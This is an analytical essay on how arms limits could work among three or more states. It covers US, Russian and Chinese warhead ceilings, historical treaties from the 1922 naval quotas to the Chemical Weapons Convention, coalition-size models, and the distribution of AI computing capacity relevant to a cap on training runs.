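*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally from the Federation of American Scientists with figures for early 2026, counts warheads in three ways. Deployed strategic warheads are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. The military stockpile adds those in storage and those for shorter-range weapons. The total inventory also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The table shows what an equal ceiling, a freeze and a cut of 20 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration) would mean if the new dialogue did turn to limits.

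| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployed strategic warheads** | 1,670 | 1,796 | 34 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,550 | Remove 120 | Remove 246 | May add 1,516 |
| Freeze | 1,670 | 1,796 | 34 |
| Cut of 20 percent | 1,336 | 1,437 | 27 |
| **Military stockpile** | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Cut of 20 percent | 2,960 | 3,520 | 496 |
| **Total inventory, with retired warheads** | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |

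The American and Russian figures are above 1,550 partly because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, while this tally counts all the weapons at bomber bases.

The United States would have the strongest objection to an equal ceiling. It would be held near its present level, while China could deploy about 46 times as many warheads as it does now. If China used its whole allowance, Russia and China together would have 3,100 deployed warheads to the United States' 1,550. Russia would get equality with the United States, but it could complain about the 400 warheads that Britain and France deploy. China would have little reason to dislike the number, but it would still object to the inspections and to a rule that left thousands of American and Russian warheads in storage.

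China would be the main opponent of a freeze. A freeze on deployed warheads would hold it to about 2 percent of the American level and prevent it from arming most of its new silos. A freeze on the stockpile would let China move warheads out of storage but prevent the growth to 1,000 that the Pentagon expects. China would also have to declare how many warheads it has, since 620 is an outside estimate. Russia would probably be the most comfortable with a freeze, because it would keep a small lead over the United States. Some American senators would dislike that lead for the reason Jackson gave in 1972.

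China would object to an equal percentage cut even more than to a freeze. A 20 percent cut would remove 740 warheads from the US stockpile, 880 from Russia's and 124 from China's. The United States would still have about six times as many as China, and China would be shrinking an arsenal that its leaders already consider too small. Washington might object as well, because Russia would keep its lead. The equality that Fu Cong proposed in 2020 would be far harder on the United States and Russia. To match China's 620 warheads, the United States would have to eliminate 3,080 and Russia 3,780.

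Changing what the treaty counts would change the objections. China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, according to Kristensen and Korda, although many of its silos may be empty. A freeze on those launchers alone would protect China's lead and let it keep filling the silos, so the United States would probably object most strongly. The Arms Control Association proposes a broader freeze, under which the three countries, Britain and France would add no missiles or bombers and put no more warheads on those they have. Including Britain and France would answer one of Russia's complaints, but China would still have to stop while it was far behind the United States and Russia in warheads.

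## Have arms ceilings ever held among three or more states?

Any way of dividing a nuclear ceiling among the United States, Russia and China would give at least one of them a serious complaint. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy faced the same difficulty with battleships, but they agreed on a limit for each in the Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922. Those limits lasted until the end of 1936. New START, which had only two members, lasted only about two years longer.

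### Five navies in fixed proportions

The treaty limited aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every capital ship that each navy could keep and sets a lower or higher total for the ships that would eventually replace them. The table gives tons of 2,240 pounds. The first column includes the new ships that Britain and the United States still had to finish.

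| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Quota for their replacements | Replacement quota as share of America's | Quota for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526,000 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 559,000 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,000 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 218,000 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 180,000 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

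The quotas came from a surprise proposal by the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, on the conference's opening day in November 1921. He proposed that the powers stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had, which would leave the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, and suggested that Britain scrap 23. American admirals had wanted to build more ships to reach a ratio of 10:10:5.

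Hughes's plan covered only three of the ten pairwise balances among the five members, those between the American, British and Japanese navies, and left France and Italy for later. It started from roughly each navy's existing strength, but the delegates could not agree on what that was. The American figures gave credit for unfinished ships, of which the United States had many. The Japanese delegation put the real ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that the plan's ratio was not based on an exact calculation of need and called it "a practical principle of easy application".

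Britain accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford a building race it expected to lose. But it did not want to be the only European country under a limit, so France and Italy had to join too. France at first demanded 350,000 tons, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, and settled for half that after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines. France had to shrink its fleet by a fifth to reach the same quota as Italy, which gave up almost nothing, and this became a problem eight years later.

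Countries outside the treaty hardly mattered at first. The peace settlement of 1919 had disarmed Germany, and nobody invited Soviet Russia. The treaty also barred members from selling or giving warships to other navies, or building ships for them that exceeded its size limits.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent and later left

No ratio could satisfy both the Japanese and American navies. Japanese planners believed they needed 70 percent of the American fleet to win a war close to home in the western Pacific. The historian Tadashi Nakatani explains in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) that the US Navy had reached much the same estimate, so the American delegation asked to hold Japan to 60 percent.

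Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, got around this by offering to accept 60 percent if Britain and the United States built no new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The nearest large bases they could develop would then be at Singapore and Pearl Harbor, each more than 3,000 miles from Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out that Hughes gave up little, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Katō also thought Japan would lose a building race, so a treaty that held the Americans to a fixed lead was better than no treaty.

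Hall concludes that the bargain gave Japan control of the waters off China despite its smaller quota. But the Japanese public heard mainly about the ratio. Many naval officers and nationalists saw it as an insult to Japan, and Hall calls the ratio a "disastrous mistake" because it isolated the Japanese leaders who favoured cooperation with the West. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan close to the 70 percent it had wanted in smaller warships and the same submarine tonnage as Britain and the United States. It still set off a constitutional crisis in Tokyo, and civilian leaders lost control of the navy.

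Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from any one member ended the treaty for all five, whereas the 1963 test ban would still bind the other members if one country left. At a new conference in London, Japan demanded the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were confident of winning an arms race.

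Japan had also been cheating. Hall reports that some of its cruisers, officially 10,000 tons, were about 3,000 tons heavier. The cheating probably mattered less than the change in Japanese politics. Katō had accepted a lower number to keep good relations with the United States, but the governments of the 1930s were conquering parts of China and no longer valued those relations enough to do the same.

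### What the London treaty did about France and Italy

The Washington quotas did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a race to build cruisers followed. When the five powers met in London in 1930 to limit these ships too, Italy said it would accept any limit, however low, as long as France had the same one, but France refused to accept equality with Italy a second time.

The other three went ahead without them. Part III of the 1930 treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set quotas for only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. Article 21, later known as the escalator clause, was meant to protect them against building by other countries. If a member thought new ships built outside the group endangered its security, it could exceed its quota without the other two's permission, after telling them how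 much extra tonnage it needed and why. They could then each make a proportionate increase in the same class of ship.

This clause let three countries keep a ceiling while two important navies stayed outside it. But if Britain built more destroyers because of France or Italy, Japan could build more as well, and Britain would be no safer in the Pacific. Hall writes that nobody invoked the clause, for fear of upsetting the balance among the three.

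Britain invoked the clause on 15 July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, according to Papers Past's *Naval Strength*. By early September the United States had announced that it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount. Japan decided to keep extra destroyers and 15,598 tons of old submarines. The American ambassador in London reported that British officials did not find the submarines very alarming (Bingham, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) explained that none of this broke the treaty. The three navies were only delaying the scrapping of old ships, and the quotas had less than six months to run. Members used the clause as its drafters intended, with each increase drawing matching ones, but this happened too late to show whether the ceiling could have survived a real building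 race.

The rest of the 1930 treaty applied the same rules to everyone, and more countries were willing to accept those. France and Italy signed the parts that limited the size of individual submarines and their guns. Part IV covered how submarines were used rather than how many a country could have. It forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before putting the people on board in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Any country could join this part, which had no end date, and more than 40 had accepted the rule by the time war broke out in 1939. It attracted far more members than the quotas but was no more effective at restraining them. Germany had accepted the rule, yet its submarines were soon sinking ships without warning.

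Similarly, after Japan walked out in 1936, Britain, France and the United States could no longer agree on a ceiling for the number of ships, so they limited the size of each ship and its guns. France had refused a quota in 1930 but accepted these limits. The new treaty also had an escalator clause. According to the Military Wiki, members could raise the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if Japan or Italy had not signed by April 1937.

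### Two alliances, 22 armies

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in Paris in November 1990, limited the weapons an army would need for a surprise attack. Twenty-two countries form 231 pairs, each with its own balance of forces. The negotiators reduced these to one balance, between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, by giving both alliances the same ceilings. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

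Each alliance then divided its total among its members. One country could raise its share only if an ally gave up the same amount, so a shift in tanks from Belgium to the Netherlands did not concern Moscow. Another rule limited each country to about a third of all the weapons the treaty allowed, which in practice was a limit on the Soviet Union.

The equal ceilings cut Soviet forces steeply but changed NATO's little, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*. The entry adds that this would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The Soviet Union was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe, so the treaty is weaker evidence for group quotas than its long list of members suggests.

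The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty was in force, and the Soviet Union followed in December, but the treaty survived. In the Tashkent Agreement of 15 May 1992, the former Soviet republics with territory in the treaty area divided the Soviet quota among themselves (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). They were sharing a fixed total and did not have to renegotiate with NATO. By the end of the decade the members had met their overall targets, according to the preamble of a 1999 agreement published by the OSCE, the European security organisation.

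Dividing the states into groups caused more lasting trouble. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1993), defines the eastern group by reference to the states that had signed the Warsaw Pact's founding treaty. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern total. The 1999 agreement would have replaced the group ceilings with a separate ceiling for each country, but NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023.

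A group quota therefore works only while the group's members are on the same side. The treaty could still work after an alliance, and even a superpower, disappeared, but it had no good way to deal with countries that changed sides.

### One nuclear ceiling for four successor states

START I had a similar problem within months of its signing. It limited the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic warheads, but by 1992 Soviet warheads were in four countries. Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* lists 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 1,900 in Ukraine, which briefly had the world's third-largest arsenal on its soil, though Moscow still controlled the launch codes. According to a British defence file summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 155-160 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), the treaty did not specify which weapons to dismantle or where, so it gave the four countries no guidance on how to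 divide the 6,000 among them.

Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine jointly took the Soviet Union's place and promised to work out the limits among themselves. They also shared inspections. For one type, according to an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could make ten visits a year, divided among the four countries as it chose, and the four together could make ten visits to the United States.

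Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. That meant Russia would have the whole Soviet allowance and the other three would have none. START I had five members, but only the United States and Russia had ceilings above zero.

Reaching zero took several years after the states agreed to it. Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START I in July 1992 and Belarus's in February 1993, but Ukraine held out for security assurances, compensation and reactor fuel. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia broke its assurances in 2014 by seizing Crimea, a precedent that any state can now weigh before giving up weapons in exchange for promises.

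### When the ceiling is zero

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more than 190 members. It bans all of them from keeping any chemical weapons, so nobody had to work out how much nerve gas India should have compared with Pakistan. A limit of zero is also simpler to check than a quota, because one undeclared shell is a violation and inspectors do not need to count the rest.

The burden was still very uneven. Most members had nothing to destroy, while Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. The convention eased this by giving members ten years to destroy their stocks and letting them ask for up to five more. Both countries missed even the later deadline. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The two largest owners could thus follow a different schedule from everyone else under the same limit.

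The convention also sets a uniform ceiling above zero. Each member, whether Luxembourg or the United States, may have up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack. A tonne is enough for laboratories but far too little for a war, so no country gains much by having more than another, and the limit has caused little argument. Equal ceilings on nuclear warheads have all allowed more dangerous arsenals.

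A total ban is a simple rule, but it does not make a weapon easier to give up. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is a total ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Governments accepted a ban on chemical weapons partly because their armed forces had stopped relying on them, and the United States had decided to destroy most of its stock before the convention existed. A few governments still wanted chemical weapons, including Syria, which joined the convention in 2013. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using them.

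### How much the four cases can prove

Arms ceilings have held among three or more states. Five navies kept to quotas for 13 years, apart from some cheating on the size of ships, and the ceilings on European armies held for about 15 years before Russia suspended them. The longest-lasting ceilings on long-range missiles and warheads between Washington and Moscow also held for about 15 years, though the two countries' limits on missile defences lasted 30.

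In three of the four cases, negotiators avoided setting separate limits for three or more rivals by giving one number to each alliance, leaving Russia with the whole Soviet share, or choosing zero. Only the naval treaties gave at least three potential enemies their own numbers, and those numbers lasted as long as Japan accepted third place. The escalator clause could compensate members for ships built in France or Italy, but no clause could satisfy a member that rejected its own quota. Because a ratio fixes each country's rank, it is easiest to accept for countries that do not expect to rise.

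The naval case was unusual, and one case cannot establish a rule. Hall points out that the countries involved had been allies three years earlier, the Western ones were all determined to cut government spending, and President Harding and Prime Minister Lloyd George both needed a success at home. Warships also suited a quota because navies could measure them easily and could not hide them or build them quickly. The European and START agreements came as one side was collapsing. None of these examples shows what three confident, well-funded rivals would do.

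The cases also leave out failed negotiations. Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the naval quotas to cruisers but reached no agreement. A world conference from 1932 to 1934 tried to limit land and air forces as well, and it also failed. Counting only signed treaties makes ceilings among several states look easier to reach than they were.

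## How many states must join before a limit is worth keeping?

Failed negotiations leave no treaty to study, so past cases can't show how many members a limit needs. Economists and political scientists have instead used simple models in which each state compares what it would get by joining or staying out. The answer depends largely on whether each outsider adds a little to the harm or a single outsider can cause all of it.

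### The smallest group that gains

Most professional hockey players in 1969 played without helmets, though some admitted that this was foolish. One told Newsweek that they would all wear helmets if the league made them. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used this case in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to introduce a wider class of choices in which each participant does better by not holding back, yet all would be better off if everyone held back. The paper also gives ratifying a nuclear treaty as an example of an either-or choice. Once diplomats have drafted the text, a state can usually only join or stay out.

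Schelling asked how many must hold back before they are better off than if nobody did, and called this number *k*. A group smaller than *k* loses by holding back, while a group of *k* or more gains. Outsiders then gain even more, because they benefit from the group's restraint without holding back themselves.

Suppose there are twenty identical states. Restraint by one state lowers its own welfare by 3.5 units but gives each of the twenty states, member or not, a benefit of 1 unit. A state that acted alone would therefore lose 3.5 units to gain 1.

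| States that hold back | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 16.5 | (no outsiders) |

Here *k* is four, the smallest group whose members come out ahead.

### Why the group stops growing

No world government can make a state keep a treaty, so economists look for self-enforcing treaties, which states join and obey because it is in their interest. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

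The coalition of four passes both tests. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. A coalition of five is not stable, because a member that left would get 4 instead of 1.5 while the other four continued. Members of every larger coalition also gain by leaving. Even if all twenty states had joined, one that left would get 19 instead of 16.5. The stable coalition produces a total gain of 66 for the twenty states, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if all of them joined.

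Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the similarly gloomy conclusion that a self-enforcing treaty can do little when many countries share the resource. He found this in two models, both more elaborate. In one, the number of members, the treaty's terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on each other. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly, and a punishment counts only if they would not prefer to call it off and renegotiate.

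Letting members choose how much to do doesn't help much. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that members of such a coalition do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving. But the punishment is weak. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) works through a standard version in which the coalition can have at most three members. With four, each would gain 4.5 units by staying and 6 by leaving, while with three the two amounts are equal. Making the pollution more harmful does not enlarge the coalition, because members then ask more of each other, and the burden of membership rises as fast as the benefit.

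Real environmental treaties often have many more members than theory predicts, which economists call the paradox of international agreements. One possible explanation is that many of these treaties ask little of their members. Harstad offers another, in which members also choose how long the treaty lasts. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement and wait for that country to return. Countries invest less in clean technology when they expect to renegotiate soon, because those that have already invested will face demands for deeper cuts. This also hurts the country that stayed out, so the threat of a short agreement can hold a larger coalition together.

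Schelling also raised the possibility that the outsiders could form their own coalition. In the twenty-state example, once the first four states had committed, another four could hold back together and get 4.5 each instead of 4. Five groups of four would include every state, and no state would want to leave, because its group would collapse without it. This depends on every state believing that its group would collapse and that no other group would let it in, which is a demanding assumption.

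### A rule that everyone must join

A minimum participation rule can achieve the same result with one treaty. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until all twenty states join. A state that refuses no longer gets a free ride worth 19, because its refusal stops the treaty. It gets 16.5 by signing and nothing by staying out, so all twenty identical states sign.

The rule works only if states believe the others would stick to it. If one state refused to join, the other nineteen could still gain 15.5 each by going ahead without that state, so they would be tempted to write a new treaty that let them. A state that expected this would have a good reason to refuse.

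States also differ in how much they give up by restraining themselves. Suppose one of the twenty would lose 25 instead of 3.5. Even if every state joined, it would end up 5 worse off, so it refuses, and a treaty that requires all twenty fails. A rule that required only nineteen would leave each member with a net gain of 15.5. The group as a whole is also better off without the reluctant state's restraint, because that state would lose 25 while the benefit to all the states together would be only 20.

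Under the rule of twenty, the reluctant state could also demand payment for signing. It needs at least 5, and the other states would each pay up to 16.5 rather than lose the treaty, so the total price could be anywhere from 5 to 313.5. Under the rule of nineteen, its signature would be worth only 19 to the others, but it would give up 24 by signing, so they would not pay enough to persuade it.

Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a study that tested such rules in economic experiments. The study adds that little is known about how well these rules promote cooperation. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice asked why countries with an incentive to free-ride agree to bind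 themselves this way. In their model, the countries choose the threshold themselves and settle on one that sustains a coalition of some, but not all, of them. This may explain why such rules are common, but it doesn't show that governments pick the right threshold.

### How Kyoto's threshold helped Russia

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases from industrial countries, could take effect only after at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. No particular country had to ratify, unlike under the 1996 test ban, which listed 44 states that must. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those 1990 emissions and Russia for about 17 percent, so neither could block the protocol alone.

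This changed in 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The other industrial countries together had about 64 percent, but only about 47 percent without Russia. Russia now had a veto that nobody had meant to give it, and it used it to win concessions. At a conference in Marrakesh later that year, the other countries nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

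Other countries could meet Russia's conditions for joining partly because the protocol required so little of it. Its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, and its emissions were already far below its limit. A state with the same veto but high compliance costs could have stopped the protocol.

A threshold based on shares is still more flexible than a list of named states, because several smaller emitters can make up for a missing large one. But if enough large emitters leave, the smaller ones can no longer make up the difference. A drafter who wants to avoid such vetoes would have to check whether the threshold could still be met if the state most likely to refuse did so, and then if a second state also refused.

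### When one outsider can undo the benefit

So far, each state's restraint has added the same amount to everyone's welfare. Economists would call the harm additive, as fallout from atmospheric tests was, because each polluter makes it a little worse. With one assumption changed, the benefit of 20 arrives only if all twenty states comply, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If nineteen comply and one does not, the nineteen lose 3.5 each.

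This all-or-nothing harm reverses the advice about participation rules. If the harm were additive, it would be a mistake to let one reluctant state stop the other nineteen. Here, a treaty of nineteen is worse than none because its members accept the burden of the limit without preventing the harm, and a rule requiring all twenty to join protects them from that. States also have no reason to free-ride, because a limit that fails without them gives them no benefit. A state for which the limit is an ordinary burden will gladly comply if it is sure that the others will. But one state that is unwilling to comply, or unable to control what happens on its territory, is enough to ruin the arrangement.

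If the members can pay a state to comply, they have much more reason to do so than in the additive case. The state with a cost of 25 would still lose 5 by complying, but its compliance is worth 16.5 to each of the others, so they could easily make up its loss. It could, however, hold out for far more than 5.

Many harms fall between the two extremes. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs if more than 40 boats operate at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to operate a third of the time, they have 30 boats out at once, and the harbour still works when the other ten owners bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them must take part, because even full participation puts 40 boats on the water. Whether a limit works in such cases depends on how many unrestrained actors the system can bear, and a limit that works today may fail when more actors can do the thing it restricts.

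States may also not know where the danger point is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated catastrophe. Even after a warning narrowed the possible range of the threshold, a group had to contribute $132 to be certain of safety, and groups did not contribute that much. Together with earlier experiments, the results suggest that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30 and 10 percent of the threshold before people cooperate reliably. The players had only small sums at stake, so the percentages may not apply to governments, but the reasoning probably does. If nobody knows which violation will cause the disaster, each state can tell itself that its own is harmless.

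Common labels for global problems can obscure this difference. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, sorts global public goods into five types. A "weakest link" good depends on whoever does least, an "aggregate effort" good depends on the total, and a "mutual restraint" good depends on countries not doing something. It classes nuclear non-proliferation as a mutual restraint good. But restraint can be additive or all-or-nothing. A tenth nuclear-armed state would make the world more dangerous without wiping out the benefit of everyone else's restraint. In contrast, one laboratory that released an eradicated disease could undo the work of every country that helped eradicate it.

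### Do more members make a treaty weaker?

A treaty can have many members because it requires little of them. Political scientists call this a trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth (how much members must change their behaviour). In 1998, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that treaties that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that start with many.

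Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, to illustrate the argument that broader membership leads to a looser limit. If all eleven join and vote on a single limit, they adopt the one the sixth country prefers. If only the five greenest join, they adopt the third country's preferred limit, which is much tighter.

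Gilligan objects that this depends on every member having the same limit. In a numerical example, four countries would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. When each country can have its own limit, a treaty among all five cuts the total to 2.2, compared with 3.5 for a treaty without the fifth. The other four also cut less when the heavy polluter is excluded, emitting 1.5 between them instead of 0.8, because they make their cuts partly in return for its cuts.

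The fifth country would still prefer to stay out. It joins in Gilligan's model because no treaty can take effect until every invited country accepts, which works like the rule of twenty. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties don't usually require this. The argument shows that different limits can remove one reason to keep reluctant states out, but it doesn't show how to get them to join.

A uniform arms limit has to be acceptable to the most reluctant state whose membership the others need. Setting a separate limit for each state avoids this problem, but rivals then have to agree on how much each one gets. Thompson and Verdier describe a similar choice in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on those that would have joined for less, while making a separate deal with each state takes many more negotiations.

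Evidence from treaties is mixed. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears when a group of countries first makes a trade agreement, because members of a large group want more varied things, but not in the agreements that follow. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) think in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the idea is too simple, since a treaty can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. The 1963 test ban, for example, was deep on atmospheric tests but shallow on underground ones.

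### Secrets between rivals

These models mostly assume that states can see what the others are doing. Schelling warned that this is a special case, and often an especially easy one. Military rivals may find this condition the hardest to meet.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of this by agreeing to the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they wanted.

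Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and this can prevent a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another wants to check that it does not. Inspections must be thorough enough that they would probably catch a cheat, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather use what it learned to attack or to win an arms race. If the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

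The theory fits several cases well. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which they could count without inspectors, but not aircraft. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 missile treaty succeeded after the two sides settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

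By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question staff of the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

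Coe and Vaynman also point out that a limit of zero may need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when there are supposed to be none. They expect states to accept inspections more easily at civilian sites that hold no military secrets.

Their three main settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important the problem could be, but not that it caused all of this spending. In the model, a state will give up arming if it gets enough in return on the issues in dispute, but some rivals may have no such bargain. China and the United States, for example, might not find a concession over Taiwan that both would accept, even if each could see every warhead the other had.

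### Rivalry and unequal power

Coe and Vaynman's main model has only two states, so it cannot show how many members a treaty needs. The coalition models can, but they leave out rivalry. In the twenty-state example, a member with 0.5 points does not mind that an outsider has 4, but a military rival would. Suppose one outsider is the other states' rival, and each member counts its 3.5-point disadvantage as a further loss of 3.5. Each member of a four-state coalition would then have −3 points. The coalition would need at least seven members to break even, or it could bring the rival in and remove the disadvantage.

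The models also tend to treat all states as equals. Schelling suggested a partial remedy: counting a state as two if it both causes and suffers twice as much harm. This works for some kinds of pollution, but often a small country can suffer greatly from what a large one does and have almost no effect in return. The three founders of the 1963 test ban account for 93 percent of the explosive energy of all atmospheric tests ever held, so their restraint mattered far more than that of the hundred-odd governments that signed after them. For a limit of that kind, the number of members is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping, and it makes sense to start with the few states that could do most of the damage.

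## Could a cap on AI training runs take in many states?

The few states that could do most of the damage with AI are easy to name. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If a cap on training runs bound only those two countries, it would cover about four-fifths of the world's capacity. The remaining fifth would be enough for thousands of runs above the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

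### Where the computing power is

The most advanced models come from the same two countries. Dror Poleg, a commentator, charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train them. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, counts 104 notable language models from the United States in 2024 and 2025, 62 from China and nine from South Korea, which ranks third.

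The ranking of countries after the first two in computing capacity is less clear. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) built an inventory of AI data centres to estimate their emissions, measuring capacity in electrical power rather than chips. In 2024 the world had 13.8 gigawatts, 67 percent of it in the United States. Companies' published plans would raise the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 percent in the United States, 5 percent in China and 3 percent in Britain. The ten countries with the most capacity would have 93 percent.

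The table gives the smallest group of states that would reach each share of capacity. Its middle row uses older figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent.

| Measure | 80 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | United States and China | More than two | More than two |
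| Performance of large clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | United States and China | United States and China, roughly | More than two |
| Power capacity planned for 2030 (Xie and colleagues) | United States, China and Britain | Seven to nine | More than ten |

The range of seven to nine countries follows from the published shares. Every country below Britain would have less than 3 percent, so getting from 81 to 90 percent would take at least four more of them. The tenth country's share is so small that the first nine would pass 90 percent without it.

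All these figures are based on incomplete data. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as "highly confidential information", according to a study quoted by TIME. Xie and colleagues examined 451 sites that seemed likely to do AI work and found direct public evidence of it at 181. They judged others by signs such as liquid cooling, and left sites without enough evidence unresolved. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of China's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of about a third of China's total.

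Even the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, the technology reporter Amanda Liang (2026) gives Epoch figures for July in which about 60 very large sites account for 12 million, or 27 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The world's stock of chips did not double in two months, so the two totals must cover different things. Some of the 60 sites are still under construction, which may explain part of the gap.

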